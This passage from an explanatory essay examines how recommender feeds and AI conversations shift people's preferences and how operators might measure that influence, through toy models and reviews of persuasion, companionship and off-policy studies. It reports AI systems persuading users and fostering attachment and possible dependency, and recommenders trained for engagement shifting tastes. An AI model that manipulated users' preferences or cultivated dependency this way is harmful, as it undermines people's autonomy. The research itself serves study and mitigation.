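The accounts that people followed suggest one reason why switching the algorithm off might not work. By the end, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. A person who follows an account sees its posts in either kind of feed. Among a smaller group who let researchers record their feeds, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not switched. If these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would still have reflected part of the algorithm's selection.

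The toy equation can represent this without any permanent change in taste. Suppose Martin's interest in crime news fades by a tenth each day, but during a week of extra crime stories he subscribes to a daily crime podcast. When the feed returns to normal, the podcast keeps his exposure u at 1, and his interest settles at five stories a day. An operator who saw only the feed would think Martin's interest hardly fades, because they wouldn't see that the podcast is renewing it.

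A recommender that learns from a probe can also prolong the probe's effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform meant to get users to go to bed. For about a week, when people in the treatment group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group that week, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable.

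Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had been neglecting, and that the recommender then changed what it offered. For the next eight weeks, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games and anime and a smaller share of news and books. The size of the effect also suggests that the clip was not the only cause. Only about 16 in every 100 treated users saw a clip because of the boost, which implies that those users' late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign.

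The data cover only behaviour, however, so they cannot show whether users' tastes also changed. Treated users watched a larger share of the videos they were offered, which could be because the recommender matched them better or because they came to like such videos more. To measure how long a probe's effect lasts in the person, an operator would have to stop the recommender from learning from the probe.

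### How fast the effect of a conversation fades

Arguments with an AI system move stated attitudes further than the feed experiments did, at least at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for experiments in which language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the treatment, agreement with the position ended up 9.4 points higher than in the control group, on a 100-point scale. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% of the immediate effect remained a month later in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

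In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. They surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

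Together, the two results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If it shrank by 60% every month, only 1% would remain after five months, or about 0.1 of the original 12.9 points. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.4, is higher than that. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but it counts against the toy equation, in which a shift loses the same share every day. The daily persistence a would have to be about 0.97 to match the first month and about 0.99 to match the later survey. A model with one part that fades within weeks and another that hardly fades would fit better. An operator who extrapolated from the first month would conclude too early that the person was back to normal.

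Two-week follow-ups have found no fading, though they can't rule it out. For example, in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, a conversation with an AI system raised scores for intellectual humility, and the gain was just as large 14 days later. But the confidence interval is wide enough that nearly half of the gain could have disappeared.

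In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5. Among the 47 people who returned after about two weeks, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people it had urged to be stricter about some acts, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of acts from the neutral conversations did not change significantly.

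Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings was not significant. The design could also make rating errors look like changes of mind, as the early experiments on choice did, because ratings that are extreme partly by chance tend to move back towards the middle. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because the ratings of the acts in those conversations started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this error out.

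People's behaviour can change differently from their attitudes. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points. Across versions of the conversations, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so an operator can't estimate one from the other.

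### A month of daily conversation

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how much the model behaved like a friend by adding different amounts of a fixed pattern to its internal activity. This gave five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

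Kirk and colleagues separately measured how much people liked the model and how much they wanted it. For liking, people rated how engaging and likeable the model was. The measure of wanting included sadness when the conversations ended and a desire for future AI companionship. Wanting is closer to a preference state than most of the attitudes measured in the other experiments.

Liking and wanting changed in different ways. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at parting increased over the same period, and faster for the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to those versions wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more (3.2 to 8.5). A developer who tracked only the ratings would have thought the model's influence was wearing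 off. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

Moderately warm models produced the most attachment and the most desire for future companionship, while very warm ones put people off somewhat. Here too, a single influence coefficient is too simple, because more warmth did not always have a larger effect.

In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The warm versions had raised their desire for AI companionship by only 1.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. This offers some reassurance to an operator considering a single conversation as a probe. It is weaker evidence that repetition causes the change, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. In the month-long trial, they also took their last measurements when the conversations ended, so they could not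 tell how long the increased desire lasts.

### Carry-over in a trial on one person

All these experiments compare groups, but an operator who wants to know one reader's b has only that reader to study. Doctors sometimes face the same problem and alternate a drug with a placebo in a single patient. The comparison works if each effect has worn off, or *washed out*, before the next period begins. Any effect that remains, called *carry-over*, contaminates the next measurement. Carry-over is a nuisance in drug trials, but an operator who worries about lasting influence wants to measure it.

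This toy example shows how badly the usual comparison can fail. Martin, with b = 0.5, starts at his baseline. The feed shows him one extra crime story a day in weeks 1 and 3 and no extra ones in weeks 2 and 4. The example leaves out random changes and assumes the operator can observe x directly at the end of each week. Martin's interest fades by a tenth each day in one column, as before, and never fades in the other.

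| End of week | Extra stories that week | x if a = 0.9 | x if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.61 | 3.5 |
| 2 | No | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.21 | 7.0 |
| 4 | No | 1.53 | 7.0 |
| Average of weeks 1 and 3 minus average of weeks 2 and 4 | | 1.52 | 0 |

The trial makes the feed look more harmless when its influence lasts longer. If a = 0.9, a week of extra stories raises Martin's interest by 2.61, but the trial gives 1.52. If the change is permanent, the trial gives zero, even though Martin has ended up seven stories a day above his baseline.

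Waiting longer between periods removes only the part of the effect that fades. With a = 0.9, it takes 29 days for 95% of a shift to disappear. With a = 0.97, which roughly matches the first month after an AI conversation, it takes more than three months, and by then the reader's interests may have drifted for other reasons.

Another solution is to vary the topic instead of the period. Teng and colleagues gave each person persuasive conversations about some acts and neutral ones about others, so they could compare the two without waiting for earlier effects to wear off. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could return for several conversations, each on a different issue within a study, and the analysis adjusted for how many they had already had. The researchers also avoided asking whether people thought their partner was human, since the question might have affected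 later conversations. This approach assumes that a change on one topic doesn't spread to others. The sleep campaign shows how that assumption can fail, since one celebrity clip was followed by changes in the share of games, news and books.

An operator could instead estimate the fading (a) and the influence (b) together by fitting them to the whole sequence of observations. In the table, the jump in week 1 and the decline in week 2 are enough to recover both. With a real person, the estimates would depend on the assumed form of the fading, and the follow-ups of AI conversations suggest that a single value of a doesn't describe it correctly.

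### What the averages leave open about one participant

As with questions, a small average effect can hide a few strong reactions. When an effect falls to 14% of its original size, everyone may have kept about 14% of their shift, or one person in seven may have kept all of it and the other six none. After a few months, the probe is nearly harmless in the first case but not in the second.

We also can't tell from individual scores which people changed their answers because of the AI. In the first two of the 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to various kinds of human persuader. Some of the 48% would have changed sides after a human's arguments too, and some might have given a different answer the second time without any conversation. Each person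 gave a second answer under only one of these conditions, so we don't know what they would have answered under the others.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to individual results by estimating a separate trend for each participant. They found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. But they measured wanting by sadness at parting, which they asked about only once a week. Each person's trend in wanting therefore comes from about four answers, and some people will have been put in the wrong group by chance. The pattern also occurred among people who used the cold versions of the AI, and the warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. The trial therefore can't show whether warmth caused the pattern in any particular person.

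Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out when X's algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between people. More measurements of each person would help separate a real trend from noise. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides such a dataset. It follows the same people through four weeks of conversations with an AI model on one topic and records their responses after each session.

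## What can be learned by observing a person without intervening?

All of these experiments changed what people saw or whom they talked to. An operator who doesn't want to disturb a reader could instead study the feed's existing records of what it showed her and what she clicked on. This passive observation adds no probes, but the current policy still selects what she sees, partly in response to her behaviour. That feedback makes her influence coefficient hard to find.

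### Three readers with identical records

Suppose that the toy feed sets a reader's exposure in proportion to her interest, so that u(t) = k x(t). With k = 0.5, a reader who would pick two more crime stories than usual gets one extra story. Putting this rule into the toy equation gives

x(t+1) = (a + bk) x(t) + w(t).

The records now depend on a and b only through the sum a + bk. The table compares Ruth with two new readers, Hana and Leo. All three start at x = 1, and the last two columns leave out random changes.

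| Reader | a | b | a + bk with k = 0.5 | a + bk with k = 0 | x after a week, k = 0.5 | x after a week, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ruth | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Leo | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

While the feed runs, each reader's interest in crime news and exposure to it fall by 5% a day. The feed has no effect on Hana's interest, but it accounts for almost 90% of the interest Leo still has after a week. The three readers' records would look the same even if the operator could see x directly. Random changes in interest don't help, because the feed responds to each change in the same proportion. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the 0.95, but would not show how it divides between a and bk. The readers' records differ only when k changes, for example to 0.

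### The same problem in control engineering

Engineers often have to study a machine while an automatic controller is running it, because switching the controller off would be unsafe or expensive. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) analyse an equation almost identical to the toy one in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, a conference paper that *Automatica* published in 1977. They show that infinitely many pairs of values fit the data equally well. In the toy notation, adding any amount to b and subtracting k times that amount from a leaves the fit unchanged. Knowing the controller's setting does not help, so an operator who wrote the feed's code and knows that k is exactly 0.5 still can't find b. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) warns that engineers studying heat exchangers may be able to determine a quantity when they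 set the input themselves, but not when a controller sets it.

Gustavsson and colleagues describe two remedies, learning a from another source or collecting data under two values of k. Leo's sums of 0.95 and 0.70, for instance, give b = (0.95 − 0.70)/0.5 = 0.5. In general, if nothing else varies the input, the number of different feedback rules must be at least one plus the number of inputs divided by the number of outputs. Two rules are enough for one topic and one measure of interest. A feed that adjusts ten topics while its operator tracks a single overall measure would need at least eleven.

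Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, also look for a way to avoid probes, which push a machine away from its intended behaviour. They prove that switching among enough controllers almost always makes the unknown values identifiable. They also cite an earlier result that a single controller is usually enough if the unknowns can take only a few known values. If the operator knew that a reader had to be Hana, Ruth or Leo, a feed with k = 0.4 would tell them apart, because their sums would be 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90. But real readers are not limited to these three types, and with k = 0.4, someone with a = 0.75 and b = 0.5 would have the same records as Hana.

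Real feeds are more complicated than u = kx, and this can help. If the feed responds to yesterday's interest instead of today's, the equation becomes x(t+1) = a x(t) + bk x(t−1) + w(t). For Leo, today's interest then has a weight of 0.70 and yesterday's a weight of 0.25, so an operator who knows k can calculate b. But this assumes that yesterday's interest affects tomorrow's only through the feed. If b were 0 and a reader's own interest depended on the previous two days with the same weights, the records would be identical. Gustavsson and colleagues show that this problem is general. When the feedback rule is fixed and has no randomness, an observer can't tell from the data afterwards whether the assumed form of the system was right.

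### Changes that nobody planned as a test

When a person's exposure changes for reasons unrelated to her preferences, the change is a *natural experiment*, which can separate a from b without a deliberate probe. For example, a service might update its recommender and cut k from 0.5 to 0. Comparing a reader's records before and after the update would reveal b, provided that her a and b stayed the same and nothing else affected her interest in crime at the time. The last condition could fail if, for example, the update came in September, just as she returned to work after the summer.

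The operator must also know what the policy was in each period. A recommender may not return to its earlier policy after a temporary change, such as the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied. If it doesn't, an analyst who assumes that k is back at its old value will get b wrong.

An outage caused by a technical fault has the advantage of affecting everyone, whatever their tastes. But the usual assumption that exposure falls to zero is doubtful. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for almost six hours. Isaac Crosby, a fellow at the research centre CGO, calculated that they lost 23.6 billion minutes of use, just over a third of which went to other social media and streaming services. A feed also records nothing while it is down, so the operator has to infer any change in a reader's interest from her behaviour when she returns.

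Breaking ties at random varies what a reader sees without interrupting the service. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the recommender picks a side at random whenever articles on both sides have earned the same share of clicks. The pick can't depend on the reader's mood, but it is useful only if the system records that it was random. Tied items in a working feed may also be very similar, and a random choice between two crime stories doesn't change how much crime news the reader sees.

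Researchers at Netflix have used accidental variation of this kind on a large scale. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) compared users who had been recommended different titles, after accounting for the information the recommender had about users and titles. They assumed that the remaining differences in recommendations were effectively random, because the system randomises some recommendations in order to learn. A separate randomised experiment supported their model's predictions of how viewing would change. But they needed records from about two million users, and the model assumes that recommending a given title has the same direct effect on everyone, so it can't identify who is more susceptible to recommendations. It also measures what people watch, not whether a recommendation changes their later tastes.

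Breaks from the service are the least trustworthy natural experiments, because people choose when to take them. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) tested how much such choices distort the results, using four randomised experiments on Twitter features such as the algorithmic feed and personalised notifications. Between 1% and 10% of the people who received each feature turned it off. The researchers compared them with those who kept it, adjusted for plausible differences between the groups, and checked the resulting estimates against the randomised results. The estimates were poor for all four features and had the wrong sign for three.

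That study compared different people, but one person's breaks raise the same problem. Ruth may stop using the feed because she is tired of crime news. If her interest is lower when she comes back, the operator might conclude that the feed had been sustaining it, when her interest had in fact fallen first and led her to take the break. To correct for this, the operator needs to know why she left. Milli and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". Platforms offer such choices partly because they lack a good model of what users want, but they usually need one to analyse the choices correctly.

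### How many natural experiments one reader would need

The toy model gives a rough estimate of how many such events are needed to learn b. Suppose again that σ is 0.2, and that the operator can see x directly and already knows that a + bk = 0.95. If exposure drops to zero for one day when x = 1, the expected values of x the next day are 0.95 for Hana, 0.90 for Ruth and 0.70 for Leo. The random change is as large as most of the differences between these values. The operator would need three such days to tell Leo from Hana, and 64 to tell Ruth from Hana, if the standard error is to be no more than half the difference in expected values.

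Ties would be more informative if each one randomly added or removed a whole crime story. Sixteen such ties would be enough to distinguish Ruth from Hana by the same standard. A permanent change to k = 0 provides data every day, but on many of those days interest is near its baseline and there is little to fade. The standard error of the estimated persistence after n days is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), so the estimate would take about a month for Leo and ten months for Ruth. Ruth's tastes might change for many other reasons in that time. The operator would also have to use clicks, which are a much noisier measure than x.

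Even a randomised experiment on one person can give a result that depends on the statistical model. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes an experiment that two researchers carried out on themselves over eight three-day periods. In some periods, they slept no more than four hours on the first night. A monitor measured their blood sugar about 100 times a day. Only one researcher produced enough data to analyse. Short sleep at first seemed to raise that person's blood sugar slightly (p = 0.023), but the effect was no longer discernible after adjustments to the statistical model (p = 0.66). A person's feed-reading history is unlikely to contain eight comparable interruptions, let alone randomly timed ones.

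### What the records leave out

Without randomisation, anything else that happened to the person could explain an observed change. In *Person as Population*, Daza (2019) sets out the conditions for estimating an effect from one person's ordinary records, and applies the method to six years of his own weight and physical activity. The analyst has to account for anything that affects both the exposure and the outcome. The records must also satisfy *overlap*, meaning that each level of exposure occurs under each set of relevant circumstances. If Ruth sees few crime stories only when she is abroad, her records can't show how seeing few of them at home would affect her.

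An estimate based on observation can be wrong if it leaves out a common cause, such as a famous trial. Suppose that during the trial the feed shows Hana two extra crime stories a day because more are available, and conversations at work raise her interest in crime stories by 0.6. An operator who compared those days with ordinary ones would estimate her influence coefficient at 0.6/2 = 0.3, although its true value is zero. The operator could adjust for the trial because it was in the news, but not for a private event the operator didn't know about, such as a friend of Hana's joining the police.

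The preference state x also can't be observed directly. When a feed shows more crime stories, a reader may click on more of them even if her x hasn't changed. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on online shopping searches, says that recorded behaviour depends on an item's position and popularity as well as on the user's interests. The choice model has to separate these influences, and any error in it can be mistaken for a change in preference.

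Records of exposure are often incomplete too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyses six months of data from a mobile news app whose recommendation logs omit some items that readers might have seen. New users had to state their interests and could revise them later, but the available data contained only the current version, so there was no full record of what a reader had stated before a revision.

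Finally, the feed may have changed someone before the records began. Suppose it had shown Leo one extra crime story every day for a year. His interest would have settled at 0.5/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.7 stories a day above his original level. If logging started then and the feed didn't change, the operator would see a steady reader and might mistake his current taste for his original one.

### High drift scores from unchanged tastes

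Researchers who build recommenders sometimes measure preference change directly from purchase records. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) did this for 99,355 Amazon customers who had reviewed electronics, clothing, shoes or jewellery. It divided each customer's reviews into calendar months, an average of 5.7 active months per person, and calculated three quantities.

Bae compared the categories a customer reviewed in one active month with those in the next, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. The average was 0.795. Bae also measured the share of items each month that the customer had not reviewed before, which was 100% for the typical customer, and how much average ratings varied from month to month. Bae then combined the three measures into a drift score. The median score was 0.70 and nobody scored near zero,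 so Bae concluded that nearly everyone's preferences change substantially.

A customer with completely fixed tastes could get similar scores. In a toy example, Tom likes five categories equally and always will. He reviews one item a month, from a category picked at random. Two successive months have a one-in-five chance of matching, which gives a divergence of 0, and a four-in-five chance of differing, which gives a divergence of 1. His average is 0.8, almost exactly the figure for the Amazon customers. With so few items a month, the measure mostly reflects chance.

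A simpler explanation for the novelty rate is that customers rarely need a second copy of an item such as a phone case. Someone who buys a phone, a case and then headphones has a novelty rate of 100%, but he may have wanted all three from the start. We should therefore expect a rate of 100% whether or not tastes change. The drift score averages three parts, each scaled from 0 to 1, so this part alone gives the typical customer a score of at least 0.33. The absence of scores near zero is therefore not evidence that preferences changed.

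Bae's own tests also give reasons to doubt that the scores measure real change. Removing the parts of the model that represent the direction of change reduced the quality of its recommendations by less than 0.2%, and in one case improved it slightly. If the scores measured real change, we might expect past purchases to be a worse guide for high-drift customers. Yet SASRec, a standard model that predicts the next item from a sequence of earlier ones, ranked items better for customers with high drift (0.062 on a common measure of ranking quality) than for those with low drift (0.048). This is only weak evidence, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they buy. A more direct test would be to shuffle each customer's reviews among the months. If the scores stayed the same, they would not be evidence of change over time.

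Some of the remaining change may be seasonal, as Bae acknowledges, and some may come from people discovering their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn their tastes from experience and finds that what they learn depends on which things they have encountered together. A reader who tries her first crime podcast and loves it will choose differently afterwards, so her preference state has changed, but the podcast may have revealed a taste she already had.

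Even a perfect measure of drift would not measure influence. In the first toy example, the feed was sustaining Ruth's interest, although her interest didn't drift at all. Hana's interest drifts every day, but the feed causes none of that change.

### What passive records can support

If the policy stays the same, the operator can predict tomorrow's interest without knowing b. The best prediction for Hana, Ruth or Leo is 95% of today's x. This prediction can fail when the policy changes. After a week without the feed's response, a forecast of 0.70 would still be right for Hana but more than eight times too high for Leo.

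*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for such predictions when people repeatedly choose between two options. The method uses an option's share of a person's past choices to estimate the probability that she will choose it, giving more weight to stronger choices, such as larger purchases. The relationship between share and probability can take any shape, as long as a larger share never lowers the probability, but the method assumes it is the same for all users. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of users, so halving it takes eight times as many users.

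A rising curve of this kind doesn't show that choosing an option makes people want it more. Suppose half of all readers choose crime 80% of the time, the other half choose it 20% of the time, and these rates never change. Someone who has mostly chosen crime will probably choose it again, even though their past choices haven't changed their preferences. The curve would also rise if a recommender showed people more of what they chose before. In all these cases, the curve can predict choices well, provided the mix of people and the recommendation policy stay the same.

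Passive records can also narrow the range for b if the operator knows something about a. Suppose good evidence showed that an interest in crime news, left alone, keeps between 85% and 95% of its strength from day to day. A measured sum of 0.95 with k = 0.5 would then put b between 0 and 0.2. Without such evidence, a could be any value from 0 to 1, and b could be between −0.1 and 1.9.

Sometimes the records suggest that the feed may be increasing a person's interest. Martin, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, would have a sum of 1.15 under this feed, so his interest would grow by 15% a day. If interests don't grow that way by themselves, a can't exceed 1, so b must be at least 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. A real interest can't grow like this for long, and a series of outside events could produce the same pattern for a week or two, but the pattern would justify checking whether the feed is responsible.

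An operator can also monitor the feed itself. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) tracks the share of recommended videos on a given topic over the course of a study. A steady rise means the person's exposure to the topic is increasing, whether or not her preferences are changing. The click rate is harder to interpret. In Rossi and colleagues' simulations, recommenders that got more clicks also moved opinions further towards the extremes, but a click rate can also rise because the system has learned what someone already likes.

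Leo would trigger none of these warnings. His interest fades by 5% a day, and the feed shows him fewer crime stories each week, exactly as it does for Hana.

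## What can records made under other recommendation policies add?

Leo's records looked like Hana's because the feed followed the same rule throughout. Many services have used several rules over the years and randomised part of what they show. *Off-policy estimation* uses records made under one policy to predict the effects of another, so an operator could estimate how a new feed would affect its readers before showing it to any of them.

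### Weighting the records that match

The most direct method is to use only the records that happen to match what the new policy would have shown. In a toy example, a daily coin toss once decided whether a reader's top story would be about crime or sport. The operator now wants to know how interested readers would be in crime after ten days with a crime story at the top. The coin picks crime ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so on average only 1 ten-day record in 1,024 has a crime story at the top every day. The operator gives each of those records a weight of 1,024 and ignores the rest.

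With 102,400 records, the answer depends on the roughly 100 that match. With 1,000 records, there is a 38% chance that none match. A single reader would wait an average of 2,046 days (more than five and a half years) for her first run of ten crime days.

This method is called importance sampling. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the general rule. For each day, the method divides the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would take it, then multiplies the daily ratios to get the record's weight. If the new feed picked crime 55% of the time instead of always, the largest weight would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and almost every record would be useful. The method therefore works well for small changes in policy but badly for large ones.

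If the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, no weight can make up for the missing data, so the overlap condition applies to policies too. The feed in the previous section, which set exposure in exact proportion to interest, fails this condition for any policy that uses a different proportion.

Poor overlap can also be hard to notice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights grows from 2.8 over four steps to 256 over 16 and 5.8 billion over 64. When the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated sequences, it came out lower at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance is higher at 64, because the sample missed the rare sequences with enormous weights. An operator who judged the error from the records alone would have underestimated it for the same reason.

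Besides overlap, *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the assumption that, given the recorded state, nothing else affected both the old policy's action and the outcome. If the log left out the famous trial that misled the operator about Hana, the trial would break this assumption too.

### Using single days instead of whole sequences

Most of the discarded records still contain useful information. If the operator could see each reader's x, 1,024 ten-day records would provide 10,240 daily changes, about half of them following a crime story. The operator could estimate the effect of one crime story from those days and apply the result ten times. Jiang and Xie use a similar two-action example to show that importance sampling can need exponentially many records when a method that uses the state needs only a moderate number.

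The shortcut works only if the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A preference state is hidden, so the operator has only the history of what the reader saw and chose. Jiang and Xie point out that treating the whole history as the state brings back the original problem, because the new policy's histories must then appear in the records. To avoid this problem, an analyst has to assume something about how histories reveal preferences.

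### From recorded choices to a forecast

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method relies on such an assumption and learns from data how preferences change. Lankireddy and colleagues contrast it with studies that take a ready-made rule of preference change from psychology or from research on how opinions spread.

The method starts with what a recommender normally logs for each user, which is every *slate* (the set of items on offer at one time) and the item the user chose from it. The preference state p is hidden. It is part of a wider internal state that might include what the user expects to see next, but the method doesn't model that wider state.

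The choice model links p to the recorded choices and separates the effect of taste from the effect of what was on offer. In the experiments, the probability of choosing a type of item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by exp(β × match). The match is how well the item fits p, and β is how consistently the user picks what fits. Suppose β is 1, a quarter of the slate is crime stories with a match of 1, and the rest is sports stories with a match of 0. The user picks crime with probability 0.25e/(0.25e + 0.75), or about 48%. Someone with no preference between the two would pick crime 25% of the time.

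A transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about the next preference state, meaning a probability for each value that p might take. The choice model uses this belief and the next slate to predict the probability of each item being chosen, and training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the user's actual choices. The network is never given anyone's preferences, so it learns how they change only to the extent that this helps predict choices.

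The operator forecasts a new policy's effects by extending a user's record through simulation. At each step, the new policy picks a slate, the model draws a choice, and the program adds both to the record before estimating the next preference state. Averaging many such simulations gives a forecast for that user at each future step.

### What one person would have become

This kind of forecast starts with the person as they are now. If the old feed had already raised Leo's interest in crime, the forecast would start from that raised interest and leave out the earlier influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a separate procedure for estimating what a user's preferences would have been if another policy had been in place from the start.

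The procedure needs two more networks. One estimates the user's initial preferences from their later slates and choices. The other learns to reproduce the user's recorded path from that estimate. The operator can then run the second network from the first step, but with slates from the other policy.

The procedure recovers a belief about the user's initial preferences but not about the rest of their internal state, such as what they expected from the feed. It also recovers nothing from before the first logged interaction.

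Carroll and colleagues could skip part of this procedure in their experiments because their comparison policy was a random recommender that offered the same even mix of content at every step. Its slates didn't depend on the user's choices, so the researchers could train the network to predict preferences under that mix directly, without simulating any choices. Predicting preferences under a policy that responds to its users would require the full procedure.

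### The test on simulated users

The test used simulated users because their true preferences were available for comparison. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. At each step, users tended to adopt tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Users whose tastes were near 80° or, especially, 270° chose more consistently, which made those tastes easier to satisfy.

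Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 records of ten steps each, training the networks on 7,500 and testing them on the other 2,500. Because they had written the rule for how preferences change, they could also calculate the best possible belief about each user from the same record. The transformer, which had to learn the rule, predicted the next preferences about as well as this exact calculation. It was somewhat worse at estimating what users' preferences would have been under the random recommender.

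In another test, the model forecast how a whole group's preferences would develop under the random recommender, and the forecast resembled the true pattern. That test started without any user's history, so it supports forecasts for a population more than for a person.

The main results are for recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement, with or without a penalty for shifting preferences. Each total in the table is the sum of the three scores described earlier, which measure how well the recommended items suit users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. "True users" are the simulated users, and the "learned model" is the transformer that imitates them.

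| Recommender | Trained on | True total | Total estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The most encouraging result is that a penalised recommender trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as high as one trained on them directly (16.05). On a real service, training directly on users would mean experimenting on people.

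The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It scored the unpenalised recommender trained on true users at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and overestimated the one trained in simulation by even more. It still ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, but underestimated the benefit of the penalty by a third or more. It also reversed the order of the two penalised systems, although their true totals were only about half a point apart.

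One component score judges a system by the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. The first unpenalised system's true score on this measure was −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. An operator who used the model to choose between the penalised and unpenalised systems would still have chosen correctly, but one who approved any system with a positive score on this measure would have wrongly approved this system.

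### How much depends on the choice model

Carroll and colleagues gave their method the correct choice model. They argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because standard ways of learning the choice model and the preference dynamics together require conditions that real users are unlikely to meet. They also tried a model with the wrong values of β, and the predictions stayed close to the exact calculation, although larger errors in β made the predictions worse.

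A wrong choice model can suggest that a reader's preferences were strongly influenced when they didn't change at all. For example, say a reader chooses between crime and sport from an even slate, and picks crime with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is her preference for crime and β is how consistently she follows it. Over a month, her share of crime choices rises from 73% to 88%, so βd has risen from 1 to 2. If β is always 1, her preference has doubled. But she may like crime exactly as much as before and have become more consistent in choosing it, perhaps because she has learned which headlines lead to good stories.

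Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing choice models by how well they predict choices the network was not trained on. This can reveal that a model is bad, but it can't distinguish between two models that predict the same choices, as in this example. Their simulation avoided the ambiguity because all preferences had the same strength and differed only in direction.

The right choice model may also change with the policy. In the Netflix study by Zielnicki and colleagues, the model adds a bonus to a title's appeal when it is recommended. They note that this bonus partly reflects viewers' trust in the recommender, which would probably fall if recommendations became worse. A choice model that fits the old records could therefore be wrong for the policy whose effects the operator wants to predict.

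Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring influence without estimating hidden preferences, by comparing the choices a person would make in the same fixed situation under two policies. In the toy feed, the comparison could use the person's chance of picking crime from one standard page of stories. The standard page removes differences in what is on offer, but a change in that chance could still come from either β or d. Carroll and colleagues considered defining influence by behaviour alone but rejected the idea because such a definition no longer describes preferences.

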